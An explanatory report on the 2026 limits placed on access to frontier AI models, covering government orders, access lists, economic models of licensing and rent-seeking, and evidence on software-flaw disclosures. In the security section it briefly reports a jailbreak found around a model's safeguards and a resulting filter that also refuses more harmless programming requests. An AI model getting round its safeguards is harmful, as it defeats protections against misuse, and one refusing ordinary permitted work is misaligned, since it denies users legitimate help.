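# How restricting access to the most capable AI systems affects markets, investment and competition

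## What limits on access to frontier AI exist, and what is a second-order market effect?

Access to the most capable artificial intelligence systems became selective in 2026. In April the American developer Anthropic gave its strongest model only to organisations it had chosen. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold two newer models from all foreigners, and two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a release at the government's request. The stated purpose each time was security, chiefly to keep tools for breaking into computers away from people who would misuse them. But these limits also determine which firms can buy a valuable product, and customers, competitors and investors then adjust. Public bodies have examined such side effects for older restrictions on medicines, nuclear material, encryption, satellites and chips, but the record for AI covers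 about eight months.

### Terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Newer models overtake it, and it is usually cheap within about a year.

Most frontier models stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software call the model. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that in English averages about three quarters of a word, and they charge more for the tokens the model produces than for those the customer sends. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview under *Project Glasswing*, the access programme that opened in April. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists prices of $5 and $30. Reviewing a large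 program with two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $75 on the first model and $16 on the second. Because the developer sells a continuing service, it can cut off a customer at once.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that the model acquires in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model, and nobody, including the developer, can recall the copies. The best-known open-weight models of 2026, Kimi and Qwen, come from Chinese companies.

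Distillation lets a customer copy part of a closed model's ability without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the process as sending a trained model a massive number of questions and training another model on the answers. A developer therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a security reason, to care who its customers are.

The first-order effect of a restriction on AI access is its direct effect on those it excludes. For example, a bank that loses access to a model can no longer run the software checks it ran last week. A second-order market effect is a change in prices, entry, investment or market shares that follows from firms and investors reacting to the restriction. In this example, the bank buys from a rival supplier, investors notice, the rival's shares rise, and the rival raises capital at the higher share price. Nobody ordered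 these changes, and they affect people who were never subject to the restriction, such as the rival's shareholders. They can also outlast the restriction. If the bank has signed a three-year contract with the rival, it will not return to its original supplier when its access is restored next month. Each step is harder to establish than the one before, though, because the rival's shares might have risen for some other reason.

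### Four kinds of limit

An access list, the set of customers a developer has approved to use a restricted model, is the mildest limit in legal form. Customers join by invitation or application, and no one else can use the model. The developer can add customers or put the model on general sale whenever it chooses. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with partners first.

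Developers also use their terms of service to ban whole classes of customer by region or ownership, regardless of the customer's purpose or trustworthiness. In September 2025, for instance, Anthropic extended its terms to exclude companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not sell, including China, wherever those companies operate. Such a ban typically covers all of the developer's products and lasts until the developer changes its terms or the customer's ownership changes.

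A government can ask a developer to release a model to a first group of customers and delay wider access. The developer still makes the formal decision, but officials know who the first customers are, and everyone else waits until the government is satisfied. In the one clear case so far, this took less than two weeks. A developer can in principle refuse, but how free it feels to do so depends on what the government could do instead.

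It could instead issue a legal order, the fourth kind of limit. An agency decides, and the developer must comply. The order defines who loses access, although in June 2026 many more people lost access than the order covered. An order ends when the agency withdraws it or grants a licence, or when a court strikes it down.

### The events of 2026

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself and eleven others, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Partners were to find and repair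 such flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. It added more organisations on 2 June. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) put the number with access to the preview at about 150.

OpenAI set looser limits than Anthropic. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave verified developers freer use of GPT-5.5 for security work. Neowin, a technology news site, contrasted the thousands of developers the programme reached with the select few given access by Anthropic. OpenAI also released a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

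The government became substantially involved on 2 June, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability in cyberattack and defence. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute.

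Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block most cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed on sale. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig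 said it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model. It warned clients that they might depend on Fable 5 without realising it, through coding tools or sales platforms that use the model.

By 26 June, access to the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI was restricted. That day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Hours earlier, OpenAI had announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. Roughly 20 customers were approved, none of them named, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls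 on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a fragile truce. Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 reached the general public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release.

Control of the lists has been in dispute since. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC relied on two anonymous people familiar with the matter, and a White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin,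 2026) linked the change to a government programme named Gold Eagle. The claim that officials can veto a customer rests on CNBC's anonymous sources, but the executive order's provision for joint selection and OpenAI's announcement both show that officials have a say.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework excludes open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not cover the strongest Chinese models. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Companies that want to join the "trusted partner"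 programme have had trouble finding out how it works, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. A later report in the same outlet said that by early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

It has become routine for developers to keep their own lists of approved customers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November alongside a public version, Fable 5.2. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives three ways to get access to Mythos: a verification programme for cybersecurity, another for the life sciences, and a security product for large customers. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Approved customers therefore pay no more for the restricted model than for the public one, while customers without approval cannot buy it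 at all.

### The legal basis of the 12 June order

An export control is a legal limit on passing a product or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Commerce imposed this one through an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

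Lawyers mainly doubt that remote use of a model counts as an "export", since a user in London who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not a copy of the model. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside its jurisdiction. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce the power it appeared to assume it already had. The *Harvard Law Review* essay predicts that the government will cite distillation, arguing that access amounts to transfer if a user can extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the same regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

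A separate problem is that Commerce applied Section 744.22, which deals with military intelligence in certain countries, to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for this, but acknowledged that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

On 18 June, House members wrote to Commerce about a "significant new application of export control authorities" (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left unsettled whether it had the power to impose them. Developers and investors therefore have to allow for the chance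 that it will use the same provisions again.

### The security case and the objections

Finding a software flaw is much the same task whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it, so a model that is good at it helps both defenders and attackers, and whoever gets it first has a head start. Security researchers use the term "differential access" for giving defenders strong tools early and giving them to others later or never. How strict the limits should be depends on the model's risk. A model that adds little risk can go to everybody, with active help for defenders who are slow to adopt it. A riskier one calls for identity checks and monitoring, and one that would give any user the offensive power of a state should go only to a few critical organisations that can handle it safely, with preference for those, such as software suppliers, whose repairs protect others. This is a sensible rule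 for security, but it tends to favour large, established companies, because a small firm with one part-time technician will usually be neither critical nor able to handle the tool safely, however much it needs the help.

The case for the 12 June order is harder to judge because most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, the company it targeted. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which weaker publicly available models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could also find. O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, agreed with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end, according to a Reuters report in the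 Miami Herald, though some worked for companies with an interest in the outcome, such as Nvidia, a Glasswing partner. The order did lead Anthropic to build a new filter, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refuses a larger number of harmless programming requests.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers suspected the order was punishment, since Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Others thought the company had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the lack of a transparent statutory process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, similarly criticized officials for deciding "company by company" with no law behind them.

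OpenAI objects to selective access itself, at least as a lasting arrangement. In its view, a government access process keeps the best tools from the defenders, businesses and foreign partners who need them. Attackers, meanwhile, may use open-weight models, which no access list covers, or steal a closed one. RUSI sees reasonable arguments for tiers of access, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those left out. It adds that trusted-partner status may be worth money to a company regardless of its effect on security.

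## How can a limit on who may use a model change prices, entry and investment?

Access to a restricted AI model is valuable to a company if the model lowers its costs or improves its product and no equally good model is on general sale. If some competitors lack access, the company also gains an advantage over them, which affects the prices customers pay, the developer's choice of buyers and the prospects of firms considering entry. Economists worked out most of these mechanisms decades ago for patents, import licences and transport permits. The mechanisms apply fairly well to AI models, although some of the effects reverse when a single assumption changes.

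### Two firms and one model

Suppose two firms sell the same service, such as security testing, and each decides how much to supply. The price is 100 minus their total output. A unit costs a firm 40 to produce without the AI model and 20 with it. For now, the developer charges nothing for access.

If firm 1 supplies q1 at unit cost c1 and firm 2 supplies q2, firm 1 earns (100 − q1 − q2 − c1) × q1 a year. It does best where one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue, which is where 100 − 2q1 − q2 = c1. The same condition holds for firm 2 with its own cost, c2. Solving the two together gives

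q1 = (100 − 2c1 + c2) / 3.

A firm's margin on each unit turns out to equal its output, so its profit is its output squared.

- With no access, each firm supplies (100 − 80 + 40) / 3 = 20. The price is 60 and each earns 20² = 400.
- With access for both, each supplies (100 − 40 + 20) / 3 = 26.7. The price is 46.7 and each earns 711.
- With access for one, the insider supplies (100 − 40 + 40) / 3 = 33.3 and the outsider (100 − 80 + 20) / 3 = 13.3. The price is 53.3, the insider earns 1,111 and the outsider 178.

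Limited access therefore gives customers a lower price than they paid before the model existed (53.3 against 60), but a higher one than they would pay if both firms had it (46.7). The outsider is worse off than in either case. It loses more than half of its original profit, although its own costs have not changed, because the insider's extra output pushes the price down.

The restriction also encourages the approved firm to invest and discourages the excluded one. If each firm could find a way to cut its unit cost by a further 1, the approved firm would gain about 45 a year and the excluded firm about 18, because its saving would apply to fewer units. Before the model existed, either firm would have gained 27.

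Entry depends on fixed costs, which the example has so far left out. Suppose staying in business costs 250 a year. A firm earning 400 or 711 can cover that, but an outsider earning 178 will close or never open. The insider then has a monopoly and supplies 40 units at a price of 60, the same price customers paid before anyone had the model.

### Why a developer may prefer to sell to everyone

If the developer charges a yearly fee, a firm will pay at most the difference between its profit with the model and its profit without it, given whether its rival has access. If the rival has access, that difference is 711 − 178 = 533, so the developer can collect up to 1,067 from the two firms. If it auctions a single licence instead, the loser must compete without the model, so each firm will bid up to 1,111 − 178 = 933, which is 133 a year less than the developer could collect by licensing both.

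Either way, each firm keeps 178 after paying, less than half of what it earned before the model existed. It buys because it would be no better off as the only firm without the model. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, studied this situation for a research laboratory selling to competing firms and found that the laboratory's incentive to spread its innovation is typically too low. In the example, selling to a second firm raises the combined gains of customers, firms and developer by 467, but the developer receives only 133 of that. A small extra cost of serving the second firm, such as checking its security, could deter the developer from selling to it.

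The ranking also reverses if the model cuts costs enough relative to the size of the market. Suppose the old unit cost is 60 and the model cuts it to 30. Selling to both firms still yields 1,067, but a single licence now yields 1,100, because the firm without one is almost driven out of the market. With these demand conditions, one licence pays more than two once the saving exceeds two-thirds of the gap between 100 and the old cost. In the original example that threshold is 40, so the model would have to make production free for one licence to pay as much as two. Katz and Shapiro (1985) reached a similar result in *On the Licensing of Innovations* for two producers, one of which owns the innovation. The owner keeps major innovations to itself, while equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones.

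Competition on price has a stronger effect. If customers simply buy from the cheaper of two identical sellers, giving both access drives the price down to 20 and leaves neither firm any profit from which to pay a fee. A firm with sole access can charge just under 40, the other firm's cost, and earn almost 1,200, so the developer would sell to only one firm. Fixed costs also favour selling to one firm. If each firm has fixed costs of 250 a year, a single licence makes its holder a monopolist and is worth up to 1,350, while two licences are worth 922 together.

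Other assumptions favour wide sale. Rey and Salant (2008) found that when buyers offer somewhat different products, each further licence adds variety that customers value, but also intensifies competition and erodes profits. *Patents and Licenses*, a theoretical study of industries with many firms, shows that when a developer can combine a fixed fee with a charge for use, one of the best such policies for a significant innovation is to license practically everyone. Arora and Fosfuri (1999) found that competition between owners of alternative technologies leads them to license, sometimes to more firms than is efficient. A customer turned away by one AI developer may therefore be able to get a similar model from another.

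A short access list is therefore weak evidence of the developer's motive. If customers compete as in the original example, the developer loses revenue by keeping the list short, so it probably has a reason other than revenue, such as security. But if they compete fiercely on price, the same list could be the most profitable choice.

### When the developer competes with its customers

Many developers sell applications as well as models. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for example, competes with other companies' tools that run on Anthropic's models. A supplier in this position may gain from input foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input they need or supplying it on worse terms. *Regulation* magazine's *Exclusion and Antitrust* gives a classic example. In 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its rivals. Alcoa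 bought no electricity from these utilities but wanted to raise its competitors' costs.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why this can work better than predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss until competitors give up. A firm that cuts prices this way loses money immediately, usually faster than its smaller rival, and hopes to recover it later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price rises. It doesn't need more money than its rivals, and it can profit even if they stay in the market. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the firm can get for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. This is more likely when customers have few alternatives and keep buying as the price rises. In the two-firm example, an insider that got its rival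 removed from the list would gain 400 a year (1,111 − 711), while the rival would lose 533 and customers would pay 6.7 more per unit.

How the developer charges matters as much as whom it approves. If the insider is the developer itself, it earns 1,111 by keeping the model to itself and 1,244 by licensing it to its rival for a fixed fee of 533. But developers mostly charge by use. A charge of 20 per unit of the rival's output cancels the rival's saving and leaves its cost at 40. The developer then earns 1,111 from its own sales and 267 from the charge, or 1,378 in total. It also keeps its cost advantage over the rival, which Wang (1998), in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model*, identified as the reason an owner that competes with its licensee can prefer a charge per unit. The rival still earns only 178, the same as without access, so an approved customer may be no better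 off than an excluded one.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, applied the theory to AI developers that can give rival applications slower or less reliable service than their own. In his model a developer does this when

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is the gain from drawing customers to the developer's own application. It grows with α, the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, and with m, the developer's profit margin on its application. S is that application's market share and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the revenue lost when rivals stop buying access, where p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival buys it, η is how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality the rival receives. A developer that earns most of its money from selling access has little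 reason to degrade it. Using illustrative figures, Besanson found almost no gap in quality for Anthropic's consumer chatbot, because about 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses and API customers. He considered programming tools a greater risk but knew of no public evidence that Anthropic had favoured its own.

He treats restricted models separately, using two quantities: the gap in ability between the restricted model and the one on general sale, and the fraction of customers excluded. If either is above zero, he argues, the gain from foreclosure rises with the other. For Mythos Preview he put the gap at 0.25 to 0.40 and the excluded fraction at 0.95, but these figures are illustrative, not measured. The actual excluded fraction was above 0.99, since there were about a dozen partners among more than 300,000 business customers. His proof that more exclusion means more profit also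 counts the business that moves to the developer without subtracting the fees that excluded customers would have paid. In the two-firm example, those fees determine whether more exclusion raises profit.

Besanson accepts that a restriction can be worth having even if the developer gains from it, provided it prevents enough harm. He would presume it legitimate if the developer published its reasons, admitted everyone with a comparable need, including competitors, and set out the conditions for wider release. He thinks Anthropic met these tests with Project Glasswing, which included direct competitors. But a supplier can offer generous access at first and tighten its terms once switching has become expensive. Besanson and Celani (2026) discuss this pattern, known as "open early / closed late", in a companion essay on antitrust law. A customer that would have to spend 200 to switch will accept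 terms that are up to 200 worse.

Not every such disadvantage is unlawful. Liebeler, replying to advocates of the raising-rivals'-costs theory, pointed out that American courts usually require proof of injury to competition in the market, not just to a competitor. An excluded firm would have to show what prices and output would have been without the exclusion, which is hard for a model that has never been on general sale.

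### Scarcity rents and the competition for them

If a developer charges less than access is worth, approved customers keep the difference as a scarcity rent, which is income from holding something in limited supply. Since Mythos 5.2 costs no more than the public Fable 5.2, any additional value goes to its approved customers. If the fee is zero, the insider in the two-firm example earns 711 more than it did before the model existed.

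People spend money to obtain such rents. Gordon Tullock, an American economist, pointed out in the 1960s that this spending is a social cost, and Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, independently developed the idea for import licences. The form of the cost depends on how the licences are allotted. When governments gave licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built factories they did not need. When governments divided licences among all applicants, too many small importers set up in business. When officials chose who got them, firms moved to the capital, travelled there to plead their case, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Econlib, an economics reference site, calls such spending rational for the firm but a pure loss to the economy, since it only moves income from one party to another.

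Import licences can be worth a lot to the firms that hold them. For Turkey in 1968, Krueger used a sample of goods that cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges. Wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. After allowing a 50% markup for the wholesalers' normal costs, she attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. This rent was about two and a half times the goods' original cost. Imports were 6% of national income, so at that ratio the rents came to roughly 15% of it. For India in 1964 she estimated 7.3%. Krueger did not observe how much firms spent to obtain licences, but reasoned that they would surely compete for rents that large.

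Access to frontier models most resembles the case in which officials choose who gets it. In June, the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 selected American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Chance also played a part. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the older preview version through the shutdown, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

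Firms competing for a place may do something useful, such as improving their security to qualify, or something wasteful, such as hiring a former official. Published criteria encourage useful effort, while unpublished ones, like those of the American trusted-partner programme, make contacts relatively more valuable. In the two-firm example, the outsider would spend up to 533 a year to get onto the list and the insider up to 400 to keep it off. Together they could spend more than the 711 that each would earn if both had access.

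### Licences as a barrier to entry

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry with political influence would prefer a limit on entry to a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the subsidy, while a limit keeps the benefit for existing firms. American oil import quotas, for example, cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although by his reckoning $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

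A security firm left off an access list may still trade, but if customers come to expect results that only the restricted model can deliver, exclusion has almost the same effect as being denied a licence to do business. This barrier can arise even if nobody wanted it. Stigler thought that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, which does not fit the order of 12 June, since Anthropic objected to it. He accepted that governments sometimes impose regulation on unwilling industries, but considered this exceptional. A compulsory wait before release would also burden developers by shortening the time they have to earn back a new model's training costs.

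Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. When he tried to explain why American states licensed some occupations earlier than others, more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he called the results disappointing. A later critique in ProMarket describes his empirical work as crude and notes that political scientists had already observed businesses using regulation against competitors. One of his findings suggests that political allocation can help small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. A government that answers to many small businesses might therefore give small firms access to a model that a developer, thinking only of security and convenience, would have limited to large companies.

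### Substitution towards suppliers outside the rule

All these advantages shrink if excluded firms can buy something similar elsewhere. Stigler wrote in a footnote that when regulation covers only part of a market, "the pressure of excluded supply is very difficult to resist". Suppose the outsider can download a free open-weight model that is half as useful, cutting its unit cost from 40 to 30. It now supplies 20 units and the insider 30, at a price of 50. The outsider earns 400, the same as before either model existed, and the insider's profit falls from 1,111 to 900. The most the developer can collect from selling to both firms also falls, from 1,067 to 622, because each firm can now fall back on the free model.

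Customers who lose access to a model will switch to a substitute only if it is good enough for the task and the cost of changing supplier is bearable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as adding a credible supplier but not a lower price. After allowing for speed and the number of tokens it used, it had no clear cost advantage over other frontier models. Customers with access to an American model had little financial reason to switch, but excluded customers would otherwise have had no frontier model at all. The same study infers that switching costs are substantial, because many users keep paying several times the price of open models. Some buyers also want a supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong, which a downloaded model does not provide. Banks and hospitals may therefore be slower to switch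 than small software firms, even if they all lose the same model.

### Feedback over time

Some of these effects strengthen the restriction that caused them. Approved firms gain experience with the model and, as in the two-firm example, have more reason to invest in using it well. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that learns to adapt a developer's model by using it, so that staying becomes cheaper than switching to a newcomer. When this learning is strong enough, the developer does best to charge little at first and profit later. The usage credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing participants could have the same effect as a low initial price, whatever their purpose. But other suppliers can benefit from this learning too, since a firm that spends its months of exclusion adapting to a Chinese model may stay with it after regaining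 access. In an extension of their analysis, Xu and colleagues found that customers are harder to keep when experience carries over easily from one model to another.

Approved firms also have a reason to lobby to keep the list short. In the example, admitting the second firm costs the first 400 a year before fees, while the developer gains 133 from selling to both. The developer and the firms already approved therefore disagree about admitting others. The excluded firm has even more at stake than the approved one, but in a real market the excluded firms may be thousands of small businesses, each of which would rather let the others pay for lobbying, and future entrants cannot lobby at all.

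Excluded firms weaken the restriction by paying for alternatives. In the example, the outsider would pay up to 222 a year (400 − 178) for the substitute that is half as useful. If both firms had the better model at a low price, neither would pay anything for the substitute. Suppose the substitute costs 1,000 to develop. One excluded customer would need four and a half years to cover that, but ten such customers in separate markets could do it in under six months. Excluded firms are therefore more likely to fund a substitute, and so weaken the rule, when it shuts out whole countries than when it shuts out a few firms. Their willingness to do so also depends on how long they expect the rule to last. Nobody would finance a new model to get through an interruption as short as the one in June, but they might if they expected another.

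Restrictions can lead excluded customers to fund substitutes, but Chinese developers also benefit from state-guided investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that help firms pay for AI services. Their rapid progress after an American restriction would therefore not by itself show that excluded customers had paid for it.

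## What do firms with access gain over firms without it?

In the two-firm example, the approved firm gained because the model cut its costs and its rival had nothing as good. The most detailed evidence on whether real firms gain in this way comes from software security, where much of a firm's work leaves a public record. A disclosed flaw in a product usually gets an identifier in the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, along with a date, a severity score and often the name of whoever found it. Other catalogues list the flaws that attackers are known to have used. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used these records to compare companies that had Claude Mythos Preview with companies that did not.

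### Flaws found and fixed

The 13 organisations with access are the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, which could not use any Anthropic model during the period. Mosk also tried adding Russian firms, which Anthropic excludes too, but they publish so few flaws under the CVE system that the result did not change.

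Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. This removes permanent differences between the groups, which are large here. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm published about 29 flaws a month, while the average Chinese firm published less than one. Mosk therefore compared proportional growth from the six months before the launch to the six months after.

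Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that would do the most damage, rose by about 150%. The increase included memory errors, which an AI system can easily confirm by making the program crash, and harder ones such as missing permission checks, which it can recognise only by working out how the program is supposed to behave.

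The increase appears to come from new discoveries rather than from firms publishing old flaws they had withheld. Firms reserve an identifier when they confirm a flaw and publish it later, so Mosk looked at the time between the two steps. The Glasswing firms published many more flaws that had waited 90 days or less, but the number that had waited longer did not clearly change.

Glasswing firms took no longer to repair flaws than before, at least for flaws that became public. The data come from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies and records when it reports a flaw and when the company ships a fix. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk estimates about 470 additional disclosures a month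 for the whole group. These repair times may therefore leave out a long queue of unrepaired flaws.

The effect on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, this share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large firms elsewhere. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. That was 1.7% of the roughly 380 flaws they published each month before the launch. If they publish twice as many flaws and attackers still use 6.5, the share halves without any fall in attacks.

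Mosk calls the decline suggestive and notes that the counts could hide a moderate change in either direction. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed exploits for most of the flaws they used between April and September, so a real benefit might appear later. For now, the measured gain is in finding flaws, and Mosk did not study whether the approved firms sold or earned more as a result.

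### How much of the gap comes from the access list

The comparison with Chinese firms combines two restrictions. These firms were not on the access list for Mythos, and they also could not use OpenAI's models or, because of a regional ban, Anthropic's public ones. On a US government test of the ability to write working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. A European firm left off the list could still use a model like GPT-5.5, while a Chinese firm had to use GLM-5.2. Allowing for a separate effect starting in February 2026, when Anthropic released its public Claude Opus 4.6, reduced Mosk's estimate of the increase due to Mythos from 120% to about 63%.

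A second comparison better isolates the effect of being on the list. It uses 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks, which could buy the public models but were not named as partners at the launch. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40% relative to those of these firms. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic extended the programme in June. The short period probably explains part of the difference between the two comparisons, since the gap with the Chinese firms was also only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, and widened later.

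The 40% figure is the better but less certain guide to what a large Western company lost in its first two months off the list. It is significant only at the 10% level with ordinary standard errors, though a test designed for small groups gives a stronger result. It could also be too low, since some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that got the model in April alongside the launch partners. Oracle published 67 flaws a month in April and May and 719 a month from June to September. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June either, so it is unclear whether Oracle caught up by getting Mythos or in some other way.

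Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws a month. Afterward they found 32, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the model worked. But this increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise in published flaws. Reports credited to outsiders went from 18 to 54 a month, and most of those outsiders had no access to Mythos. Public AI tools were improving over the same months, and people using them may have preferred to search Microsoft's and Google's products.

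With only 13 treated firms, one or two could account for the whole result, and the usual formulas can understate the uncertainty. Mosk therefore estimated the effect for each firm separately and tested the average of the 13 estimates. The result was still clearly positive, but the plausible range was wide, from about 40% to 240%. Leaving out any one firm gave an increase of between 100% and 140%, and Mosk found no effect when the analysis used a false launch date one year earlier.

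A statistical test cannot correct for how the firms were selected, though. Anthropic picked some of the world's largest producers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services, which have enormous amounts of code and big security teams to search it. A company with two programmers might gain much less from the same model. The Chinese firms also work under different rules, which require them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and bar them from sharing details with most foreign organisations. Mosk found no sign that China tightened these rules in April, since Chinese firms published more flaws after the launch than before it. Even so, the number of disclosures depends on what each firm decides to publish as well as on what it finds.

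### Independent researchers

Large software companies also pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw, through bug bounties. The independent researchers who live partly on these payments did not get Mythos, while the companies' own teams were now using it to search the same code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected, judging by researchers without that specialism, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They had moved to other firms' code rather than stopped work, since they were just as likely as before to be active in a given month.

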